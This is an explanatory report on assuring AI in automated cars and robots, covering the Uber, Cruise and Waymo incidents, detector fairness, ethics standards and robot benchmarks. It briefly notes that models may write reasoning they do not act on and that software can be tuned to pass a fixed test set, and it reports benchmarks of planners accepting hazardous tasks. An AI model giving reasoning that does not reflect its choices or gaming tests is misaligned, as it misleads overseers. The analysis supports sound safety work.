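Both versions are 99 per cent accurate, but the car has become more dangerous if the 300 fixed errors involve adults 50 metres away and the 300 new ones involve children 20 metres away. Even an improvement in accuracy can hide this, because a version with only 800 errors could share 500 of them with the old one and make 300 new ones.

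Some of the old evidence can be reused. Whenever the new version fails in an encounter that the old one handled, their results differ, so

p_new ≤ p_old + d

where p_old and p_new are the failure rates per encounter and d is the share of encounters in which the results differ. Developers can run both versions on recordings of a million encounters. If the results differ in 500, d is 1 in 2,000, which is five times the braking car's failure limit, so the formula alone doesn't show that the new version is safe enough. But to find the new failures, people only have to examine those 500 encounters. The recordings must resemble the streets where the car will drive, and they can't show how pedestrians would react to a car that brakes differently.

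### Three causes of distribution shift

The evidence can also lose its value even if the software doesn't change. The National Academies committee gives three causes of distribution shift, and the evidence engineers are left with depends on the cause.

If the training data have gaps, there may be no test results for the missing conditions. The committee shows stop signs that are easy to read in clear images but hard to recognise in harsh conditions. It also describes a robot whose success at grasping objects dropped sharply when the scene or the shape of its gripper changed. The gripper example shows that engineers can cause a shift by replacing a part. Fitting the braking car with a new camera that records colours differently could also cause one.

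Simulation results may not hold on real roads. To find out, engineers have to photograph real scenes, recreate them in the simulator and check whether the network makes the same mistakes on the photographs and the simulated versions.

When rare cases become common, the old results for each type of case may still be correct, but the overall average needs new weights. A detector that misses 2 per cent of adults and 6 per cent of children misses 2.4 per cent of all pedestrians if one in ten is a child, but 4 per cent if half are. Developers can calculate the new rate without another test if they recorded the results for children separately and know what share of pedestrians are children.

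Things that nobody has seen before also appear on streets. The committee therefore wants developers to run an "outer loop", in which they find unfamiliar objects, collect data on them, retrain the network and adapt the control software. This keeps the system suited to the world, but every round changes the system and can introduce new errors.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to freeze the model after installation, as in the braking car. Every car then runs the version the developers tested, and an investigator can reproduce its outputs later. But a frozen detector doesn't adapt when the streets change, so its developers need some way to find out when that happens.

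Drift monitoring compares data from the road with data from development. Developers can track the brightness of the images, the network's confidence or the share of detected people who are children. They cannot directly track the miss rate, because the car has no record of the people it missed. They can instead count late detections, although this count leaves out pedestrians the network never detects. Suppose the network normally first detects 1 per cent of pedestrians at less than 25 metres. In 5,000 encounters, that makes 50 late detections, give or take about 7. A doubling to 100 would be obvious, but in 500 encounters a rise from 5 to 10 could be chance. A large fleet may collect 5,000 encounters in a day, but a problem limited to one street could take months to show up.

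Staged release limits the harm from a bad update by sending it to a few cars first. Suppose an update goes to 30 cars that each drive 300 km a day, and it introduces a fault that appears on average once every 100,000 km. By the rule of three, the cars must drive 300,000 km in total, which takes about 33 days, for a 95 per cent chance of encountering the fault. They also have to drive in the conditions that trigger it, so a fault that involves school buses won't appear during the summer holidays.

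Developers can also keep a regression set of dangerous scenarios that every new version must pass, and add to it after each incident. Over time they may tune the software to this set without making it safer in other scenarios. For public tests, the National Academies committee suggests that a panel of experts regularly change and randomise the scenarios. A safety case can also use field data if each assumption has a measurement and a limit attached. If the case assumes that one pedestrian in 100 is a child and the cars count one in 10, the developers have to revise the argument or restrict where the cars drive.

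The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines several of these remedies for medical devices. When manufacturers apply for approval, they can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will retrain, test and release each new version, and what risks the changes carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, manufacturers can make those changes without a new application, as long as they follow the plan.

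A plan for the braking car might allow engineers to retrain the network on new images of pedestrians but not to extend it to night driving. It could require every version to meet separate limits for adults and children. Nobody would have to work out which of the network's outputs had changed, because the new version would only have to pass the agreed tests. The weakness is that people choose those tests before they know what will go wrong.

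### The Uber crash in Tempe

Less than five months before its test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, Uber cut the operators in each vehicle from two to one, Fortune reported. The NTSB found that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a layer of protection. A change impact analysis that covered only the code would have missed this staffing change.

The NTSB also reconstructed how the software classified the victim, who was pushing a bicycle across the road:

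| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
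| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The wrong classifications were perception errors, probably by learned components. A design rule made their effects much worse, because the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path each time the classification changed. It therefore kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was moving sideways. A system that had kept those positions could have predicted a collision without classifying her correctly. The requirements were also at fault, since the software assigned no goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

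The fallback failed too. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. If it still could not avoid a collision within its braking limits after that second, it only slowed the car gradually and sounded an alert. In this crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB's speed data, the car was about 22 metres from the victim when the suppression began. If it had braked immediately at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 17 miles per hour instead of 39. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the impact speed would still have been about 35 miles per hour. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

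The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber could check recordings of its operators but rarely did. Its test unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, according to Fortune.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history and to brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also put a second operator back in the car and re-enabled Volvo's emergency braking. None of these changes required a better classifier. Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is a successful regression test on a known accident, but it provides little evidence about how the software would handle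 a different one.

### The Cruise dragging accident

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

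Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Exponent found that the software had misinterpreted the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The victim's legs were visible to a side camera, but the software failed to identify and track them. These perception errors arose at least partly in learned components.

Those errors led to further harm because of the requirements and the fallback design. Pulling over after a minor side collision is sensible because it clears the road, but the car was not required to locate the person it had hit first. It moved without waiting for a remote operator to look at the images. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software to keep them stationary after a similar collision. No update or gradual drift is known to have caused the accident. Cruise had apparently not prepared for this combination of events, so a regression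 set built from earlier incidents would probably not have included it.

Cruise then made it harder for others to learn from the accident. It left the dragging out of its first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Lawyers Cruise hired to review its conduct blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, and in 2024 the company admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

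### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for these buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software had long contained a feature that keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release of August 20 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the cars sometimes registered that they were blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

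Waymo doesn't say whether this change involved retraining, though companies often use learned models for such predictions. The new predictions may have been better on average. The fault came from how they interacted with a feature that nobody had changed, and from a requirement that let courtesy towards a bus override the duty to wait for children. Change impact analysis could have shown that the feature used the predictions, but engineers would still have had to test it with a stopped school bus.

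Waymo did not deploy the release broadly until mid-September, and the first known violation followed on September 22. Its engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all affected cars between November 5 and 17. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles, though they already had the new software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered the fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

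The violations continued, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes one in Austin on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up students, then sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Human supervision failed after the car had correctly stopped, and the fallback was weak because one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

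On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. The update didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it, since the period after the fix was much longer and more people were looking for violations. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to notice and report the car. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, and the NTSB has not named a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

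Waymo responded more cautiously to another defect, in which its cars could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. NHTSA recorded in 2026 that Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. Narrowing the operational design domain in this way is often the quickest safe response, because it doesn't depend on new software working.

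### What incident reports should record

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but this requirement does not cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. The agency opened its first school-bus investigation after a media report about one incident, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), and then had to ask Waymo about others. Companies therefore need to report near misses and serious traffic violations as well as crashes.

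The National Academies committee proposes that companies report crashes and near misses to an independent, publicly funded body if the system misinterpreted its surroundings. It also wants that body to analyse the causes, and rules that force companies to upgrade deployed systems. Limiting reports to misinterpretation is a mistake, because nobody knows the cause when the report is due. The limit could also exclude cases like the one in Austin, where a person gave the wrong answer. Companies should report events based on what happened on the road and leave investigators to determine the cause.

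To separate the causes, investigators need a record like the NTSB's timeline for Tempe, with the sensor data, classifications, predictions and commands from the seconds before the event. They also need the software version and its recent changes, any messages to and from remote staff, and the state of the fallback systems. The record should include the number of uneventful encounters, because twenty violations would be a much higher rate if the cars met 1,000 stopped school buses than if they met 100,000. A later report should state whether the remedy worked.

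Aviation already does much of this. Airliners carry flight recorders, and independent agencies investigate accidents. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, in which pilots, controllers and mechanics describe near misses and other problems. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it can order every operator of that type to correct the problem.

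A driverless car has no pilot to describe a near miss, so the company that runs it usually controls both the recordings and the account of what happened. The Cruise case shows why investigators need the recordings themselves. Car companies train different networks, so one company's repair may be useless to another, but they can still share the scenario in which a car failed. Every company could test whether its cars would move with a person underneath, or drive past a stopped school bus because a remote assistant answered "No".

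## Can ethical standards be engineered as requirements?

Privacy and consent limit what a system may do, even where doing more would make it safer. Investigators need a car's recordings to explain an accident, but the recordings also show passers-by who never agreed to be filmed, and a safety requirement does not settle how long the company may keep the footage. Fairness concerns who bears the remaining risk. The braking car could meet its limit of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters even if most of its failures involved children. Accountability means that people can find out why a system acted as it did, and that someone answers for it. Cruise fell short of this, whatever its crash record, when it left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its first written report.

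These demands can conflict. Suppose the braking car deletes its images after ten seconds unless it has braked. This protects the privacy of passers-by, and anyone can test it. But it also deletes the images of pedestrians the network missed, which the developers need to check whether the network misses some groups more often. They would also have to record people's age or skin colour.

### Does a detector protect everyone equally?

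*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) was an early study of this question. Using BDD100K, a large collection of street images, it found that detectors performed worse on pedestrians with darker skin. Neither the time of day nor partial obstruction of the pedestrians explained the difference.

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight widely studied detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets, including BDD100K. They first reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned people. Their revised version of 2024, which has the more cautious title *Bias Behind the Wheel*, no longer supports this. It gives these miss rates:

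| Group | Average of eight detectors | Faster R-CNN, one of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% | 5.24% |
| Children | 43.89% | 26.06% |
| Men | 20.32% | 3.80% |
| Women | 21.52% | 4.13% |
| Light-skinned people | 30.15% | 5.91% |
| Dark-skinned people | 29.71% | 3.30% |

The average difference by skin colour is now 0.44 points and could be due to chance. Three detectors showed a significant difference, but they missed light-skinned people more often. After the revision, all eight detectors still missed children significantly more often than adults, and Faster R-CNN missed them five times as often. By day, the detectors missed men and women about equally often, but at night the miss rate was 3.4 points higher for women.

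Results for skin colour also depend on how researchers measure performance. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a test of another detector on equal numbers of images for each skin tone. The detector performed better on people with lighter skin by one measure, but showed no significant difference by another. The evidence on skin colour is therefore mixed, and much weaker than the evidence on children.

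Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children look small in images. A 1.2-metre child at 30 metres appears as tall as a 1.8-metre adult at 45 metres. If this is the main cause, a higher-resolution camera may help more than extra training images of children. Even if size explains the missed detections, they are no fairer to children.

Some differences in how well detectors find pedestrians are unrelated to the groups that discrimination law usually protects. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) examined almost 195,000 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. Detectors were more likely to miss people who stood with their legs together, held their arms straight or appeared from the side. Missing people seen from the side is especially dangerous because that is how a camera usually sees someone crossing in front of the car.

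Both teams found differences large enough that developers cannot assume an average applies to everyone. However, they tested research detectors on single images, whereas a commercial car combines many images and often several kinds of sensor, so these figures do not show how often it would fail to brake for a child.

### IEEE 7000: from values to requirements

The engineering association IEEE (2021) published a standard, IEEE 7000, for turning ethical values into requirements. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains the process. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard.

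A team first studies where people will use the system and whom it will affect. It then asks representatives of those people three questions taken from moral philosophy. What good and harm would the system do if many people used it? How would it affect people's character in the long run? Which principles do the team members consider so important that society should preserve them? The team groups the answers into core values and adds anything about them in the law or the philosophical literature. Executives and stakeholders then rank the values.

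Next, the team makes each value more specific until engineers can build and test something. For the braking car, one chain might look like this:

| Step | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Core value | Equal protection |
| Value quality | The car protects children as well as it protects adults |
| Ethical value requirement | The car fails to detect a child in time in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters, the same limit as for adults |
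| System requirement | The training data include at least 500 images of pedestrians for every 10 centimetres of height |

A separate limit on the miss rate for each group works better than a requirement for equal miss rates, which developers could meet by making the detector worse for adults. But separate limits take more testing, because the developers need 30,000 encounters with children without a failure. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, that means about 300,000 ordinary encounters, unless the testers seek out children.

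In one trial, students in Vienna analysed a system that tracks older customers inside a fashion shop. Students who had read a common list of ethical principles named privacy as the main issue. Others had not seen the list but had talked to customers in the shop. They found that customers cared most about getting help quickly and would share their location in return. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that such lists can bias a team. The trial also shows that the result depends on whom the team asks. The standard would still require the team to check its ranking against the law, and this check could move privacy back up.

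*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) describes four case studies, including one in which students identified 54 values that a telemedicine start-up's service might harm and 63 that it might promote. WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* reports that BMW and UNICEF have tested the standard successfully, but the university helped develop the method and promotes it. The counts show that the process brings up many concerns. Nobody built the same system without the process for comparison, so the counts can't establish that the finished systems treat people better. They also don't measure whether a trained network meets an ethical requirement.

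### SLEEC rules

For robots that work closely with people, researchers write social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate them with a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One of its rules concerns falls and begins:

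when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes

One rule requires the robot to call for help within four minutes of detecting a person on the floor, unless the person does not agree to a call. In that case, the robot must not make one during that time. Another rule requires the robot to call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

Each rule is reasonable on its own. But suppose a person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off one minute later. The fire rule requires a call by the third minute, while the fall rule forbids one until the fourth. If the ban lasts P minutes, the fire rule allows D minutes, and the alarm sounds t minutes after the fall, the robot cannot obey both rules when

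t + D < P

Since the alarm can sound immediately after the fall, a conflict is possible whenever P is greater than D. To find such conflicts automatically, a tool called SLEEC-TK translates the rules into a formal description of events and clock ticks. A program called a model checker then searches possible sequences of events for one in which the robot cannot obey both rules.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which removes the conflict by making P smaller than D. But the shorter ban would also apply after falls without a fire, so the robot could call for help against the person's wishes after one minute. An exception for smoke alarms would also remove the conflict, but keep the four-minute ban in other cases. People can use the software to prove that both repairs are consistent, but they have to decide for themselves how much weight to give a refusal.

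Another tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks all the rules together. According to *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), the tool detects five kinds of fault: rules that always conflict, rules that conflict in particular situations, redundant rules, rules that prevent desirable behaviour and rules that still allow harm. For the home robot, it found that the fall rule would stop the robot from calling help for an unconscious person, who cannot consent. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), the tool found a conflict between a patient's new consent settings and the task of monitoring the patient's vital signs outdoors.

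The analysis assumes that the robot can recognise a fall, a refusal or an unconscious person, which often depends on learned components. For example, to repair the rule for unconscious people, Calinescu and colleagues have the robot ask "Are you okay?" and use a neural network to check for a response. If the robot misses 5 per cent of falls, the software does not apply the fall rule in those cases, so the robot does not call for help, even though it has broken none of its rules as the software applies them.

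Some conditions in ethical rules are also matters of degree. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) quotes a rule that a healthcare robot should open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but should open them anyway if an undressed user is "highly distressed". Someone has to decide how much distress counts as high, and a neural network may then have to estimate the user's distress from their face or voice.

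Calinescu and colleagues also describe a check of a model of the robot's control software, which showed that the robot could call for help too late after a fall because it first finished fetching ingredients for a meal. The check is a useful test of the control design. However, they report no measurements of how often the real robot recognises falls or refusals, so the check does not show whether the learned components are good enough for the robot to follow the rules.

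### The York ethics assurance argument

Porter, Habli and colleagues adapted the safety case to ethics in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2023). The top claim is that using a system in a stated setting is ethically acceptable. To support it, developers argue that the system brings benefits, does no unjustified harm and respects people's autonomy, and then that it distributes benefits, risks and restrictions fairly among everyone it affects. Transparency supports the whole argument, because nobody can check the claims without information about the system.

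For the braking car, the developers would have to list who gains and who loses. The driver gains a safer journey, pedestrians gain protection but appear in the recordings, and a following driver bears the risk of ghost braking.

Porter and colleagues applied their pattern to a hypothetical robotaxi service in a city centre. The example shows how to organise an argument but provides no evidence about a trained network. People still have to judge whether a distribution is fair, which is hardest when protecting one person puts another at greater risk.

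### Sharing risk between road users

Suppose an automated car has to choose between two paths past a cyclist. Path A passes close to the cyclist, and path B brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. The software estimates each person's risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the expected harm on a scale from 0 to 1. These numbers are invented:

| | Cyclist's risk | Occupant's risk | Total risk | Highest individual risk |
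|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| Path B | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.012 |

Minimising the total risk selects path A, while minimising the highest individual risk selects path B, which protects the cyclist better but multiplies the occupant's risk by ten. Both calculations are correct. One can defend path A because it causes less harm overall, or path B because the cyclist is more vulnerable and gains nothing from the car journey.

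Neither principle is satisfactory on its own. Suppose path C gave both people a risk of 0.0119. Minimising the highest risk would select C over B, although the cyclist would gain only 0.0001 and the occupant would lose 0.0019, or 19 times as much. Software can combine the principles by minimising

cost = total risk + k × highest individual risk

The penalty is 0.021 + 0.020k for path A and 0.022 + 0.012k for path B, so the software chooses B whenever k is greater than 0.125. Like choosing a weight in a reward function, choosing k involves an ethical judgement, even though it looks like a technical decision.

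Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp published a planner of this kind in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). It accounts for the total risk, the risk to the person in greatest danger, equal treatment, responsibility for the danger and a maximum acceptable risk. In the example, equal treatment also favours path B, where the two people's risks differ by 0.002, compared with 0.019 on path A. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.015 would rule out path A. They tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios and released the code, so others can change the weights and see how the choices differ.

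Such a planner needs reliable estimates. If the occupant's risk on path B were 0.008 instead of 0.010, path B would also have the lower total, and the two principles would agree. Perception errors matter even more. If the detector misses the cyclist, the software counts only the occupant's risk, which is 0.001 on path A and 0.010 on path B. Both principles then select path A, which is more dangerous for the cyclist. A planner that distributes risk fairly therefore cannot make up for a detector that misses some groups more often than others.

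### Testable values or hidden politics?

Spiekermann and Winkler believe that once a team has agreed on its values, it can set measurable thresholds for them and later certify the system against these. Calinescu and colleagues take the stricter view that developers should cancel the project if stakeholders cannot agree on the requirements or the system cannot meet them, and they count cancellation as a positive outcome. That may work for a care robot in one home, but on public roads somebody will always disagree, so requiring full agreement would rule out every automated car.

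Critics object that formal rules can hide political choices. The value of k affects cyclists and pedestrians who never bought the car or attended a stakeholder meeting. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (Autili, De Sanctis et al., 2024) describes such people as having a passive role, because they only experience or suffer a system's decisions. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) raises a similar concern about AI in general, that companies often choose the principles for their systems without enough transparency or public scrutiny.

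This is a strong objection to letting a company choose k in private, but leaving k out would not remove the choice. A network that learned to drive by copying people also distributes risk between cyclists and occupants, but nobody can tell how by inspecting it. If k is published, people can at least challenge it.

Another objection is that rules miss context. Calinescu and colleagues themselves quote Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for every conceivable circumstance, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a set of rules has enough exceptions. Automated checks help only partly. LEGOS-SLEEC cannot find a harm that nobody has described, and it found the problem with the unconscious person because people had specified that the robot must be able to help in such cases.

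### Law as the reference

Kolt and colleagues propose using law as a source of rules for AI systems. In a democracy, laws come from public institutions that people can hold to account, and courts have long experience of balancing interests and applying old rules to new situations. They present the law as a minimum that other ethical standards can add to.

This has advantages for cars. The duty to wait for a school bus with flashing lights is public, fairly precise and the same for every manufacturer. Waymo's cars broke it when their software prioritised moving out of the bus's way. A rule that put the legal duty first would have addressed that conflict, if the software recognised the bus and its signals.

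Developers still have to decide which country's or state's law applies, how to interpret it and how certain they must be that the system will comply. Kolt and colleagues add that legal concepts such as intent don't fit AI systems well. Traffic law also relies on drivers' judgement. Most people would want a car to cross a solid line to avoid a child, even where the written rule has no such exception.

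The law often does not specify how to distribute risk either. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving forbids systems from weighing human lives by personal characteristics when they cannot avoid all danger, so a planner must not give a cyclist less protection for being older. But the law does not specify whether the planner should minimise the total risk or the highest individual risk, so path A and path B could both be legal.

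### EASA's ethics-based assessment

In a paper on AI for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists "ethics and societal acceptance" as one of four themes, alongside AI assurance, transparency and human oversight. This theme covers fairness, non-discrimination and public confidence, especially where AI influences safety decisions or uses sensitive personal data. EASA also suggests that authorities ask who remains responsible for a decision when a system is highly automated.

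*The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, an EASA presentation by Waller, names the EU AI Act as the legal starting point for the assessment. The act requires developers of high-risk systems to analyse risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety.

EASA has also surveyed aviation professionals. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that 66.7 per cent of respondents rejected at least one of the AI scenarios, and that their concerns included data protection and accountability. A survey can show which uses people distrust, but not whether a particular use is acceptable.

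EASA's 2026 summary gives no numerical limit for fairness, though such a limit may be less urgent for an airliner than for a car. Everyone on board an airliner faces much the same risk if a landing system fails, whereas a car can protect its occupants by putting a cyclist at greater risk. Privacy can be the harder question in a cockpit, for example if a system monitors pilots' faces for tiredness and their employer wants to keep the recordings.

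## Do general-purpose AI models in robots and vehicles need different methods?

The braking car's network only detects pedestrians. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data, such as text, images and video, and then adapt to many tasks. In a robot or a vehicle, one such model may interpret the scene, follow an instruction and choose the movements. Engineers can still analyse the hazards of the whole machine, test it and add guards, but methods that check parts separately or start from a short list of tasks are much harder to apply.

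### From an image and an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the robot's current state, such as its joint angles. Developers usually build it on a model that already relates images to text, as *PAMAE* (2026) explains, so that it can connect the words "green bin" with part of the picture. The VLA outputs an action chunk, which *AdaVLA* (2026) describes as a table with a row for each upcoming moment it covers and a column for each dimension of movement. A chunk that covers 50 moments and 14 joints contains 700 numbers. If the robot makes 50 movements a second and finishes the chunk before it uses new images, it moves for a full second without reacting to a hand that reaches in.

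Many VLAs calculate these numbers by flow matching, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a movement. During training, the developers mix a correct movement A with noise ε:

x = (1 − τ)ε + τA

As τ goes from 0 to 1, x moves from the noise to the correct movement at the constant rate A − ε. The network receives x, τ, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict this rate. Suppose a joint should turn by 0.30 radians and the noise is −0.50. The correct rate is 0.80, so ten steps of 0.08 take x from −0.50 to 0.30. After training, A is unknown, so the robot uses the rates that the network predicts.

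Different noise can lead to different movements for the same image, such as to the left or right of a cup. Repeating a test may therefore give a different result unless the testers save and reuse the random numbers.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google divides the work of controlling a humanoid robot between two models. A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls the whole body, while a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the steps of a task and sends the VLA a written instruction for each one. Engineers can check these instructions to see what the robot is about to do, but an instruction such as "put the pan on the shelf" does not specify how fast the arm will swing.

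### End-to-end driving

Conventional automated driving software consists of modules. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot and vehicle safety, lists localisation, perception, prediction, planning and motion control. The perception module might detect a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, the prediction module might predict that she will step into the road, and the planning module might then select braking. An end-to-end system replaces most of these modules with one network that turns camera images into a path or into steering and braking commands. Developers often train the network to copy recorded human driving, and they adjust all its parameters together to reduce the error in the final output.

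This removes the interface that engineers wrote the braking car's requirements for. The car can tolerate a network that overestimates distances by a factor of up to 2.9, but an end-to-end network doesn't have to output a distance. The developers can still test the complete car against its limit on failures per encounter. If the car fails, they cannot easily tell whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian, mispredicted her path or copied a driver who braked late. The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash partly because Uber's software had recorded a classification and a predicted path for each moment.

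Interfaces can also cause accidents. Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her classification changed, and an end-to-end network has no such rule. Developers can keep some of both advantages by training the network to output detected objects alongside the driving commands. An investigator can then check which objects the network detected, but the network may have chosen its path without using those detections. Similarly, some models write out their reasoning before they act, but they may not use it to choose the action.

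Safety cases for such systems are at an early stage. Chen and colleagues sketched one for Wayve's end-to-end driving system, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops argument patterns based on SimLingo, a driving model that also handles language.

### A task without clear limits

A household robot that accepts any instruction has no bounded task, unlike a car driven by an end-to-end model, which drives on certain roads at certain speeds. With 100 objects, 20 actions and 50 places, the robot could receive 100,000 different commands, not counting differences in the wording, the room or the people in it.

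Whether a command is safe also depends on the setting. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg, which is acceptable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. Engineers could not capture this difference in an operational design domain that lists objects and actions separately.

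Developers can limit the robot instead of the model. A robot that works in a fenced area, lifts at most 10 kilograms and never handles hot liquids has a domain people can describe and test, even if its model could attempt much more. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that systems built on foundation models typically lack both certified operating regions of this kind and verified fallbacks with exact rules for switching to them.

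### Alignment training and safety requirements

Developers of language models use alignment training to make the outputs agree better with what people want. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 88 per cent. The developers then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

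Another method replaces many of the human ratings with a written list of principles, called a constitution. A language model criticises and revises answers according to the list, and developers use the results as training data. They can also include the constitution in the instructions that a robot's model receives. Sermanet and colleagues generated such rules automatically from hospital injury reports and from pictures of ordinary rooms edited by software to include dangers. With the best constitution, the model's judgement of whether an instruction was undesirable matched people's in 84.3 per cent of cases.

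Both methods change how likely an action is. Suppose training reduces the chance that a robot hands over a knife blade-first from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If 10,000 home robots each hand over one knife a day, they will still make ten dangerous handovers a day on average. The rate may also be higher in kitchens that differ from the test kitchens. To argue that the robot is safe, developers have to specify the setting, set a limit on harm there and give evidence that the robot stays below it.

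Conventional engineering can set some limits that hold whatever the model commands. The energy of a moving arm is

E = ½mv²

so if a separate controller caps the speed of a 5-kilogram arm at 0.25 metres a second, the arm never carries more than about 0.16 joules. Feng and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people, tabulates how much force, pressure and energy the human body can withstand. They also warn that checking the text of an instruction does not verify that the resulting movement respects physical limits.

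A slow, gentle arm can still put a soft toy on a hot stove. A speed limit doesn't prevent this, and nobody can list every similar danger in advance. A home robot therefore needs both the physical limits and a model that recognises dangerous actions, though only the limits provide a firm bound.

### What robot safety benchmarks measure

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang et al., 2024) tested whether language models that plan household tasks would refuse dangerous ones. It used 450 hazardous tasks, such as microwaving eggs, and 300 safe ones in a simulated home. The most cautious of nine planning systems, running on GPT-4, rejected only 10 per cent of the hazardous tasks with detailed instructions. Another system, CoELA, rejected none of them but reached the dangerous goal in just 16 per cent of cases, the lowest share, because it was bad at carrying out plans. A low accident count in such a test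 can therefore simply reflect incompetence.

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested the leading models of September 2025 on ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark based on American hospital records of injuries. Given a written scene and four possible injuries, the three best models chose the likely one in 92.3 per cent of cases on average. When the scene was a video, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro also estimated the last moment at which the injury could be prevented, and in 56 per cent of the videos it was correct to within half a second, the time a car at 50 km/h takes to travel 7 metres.

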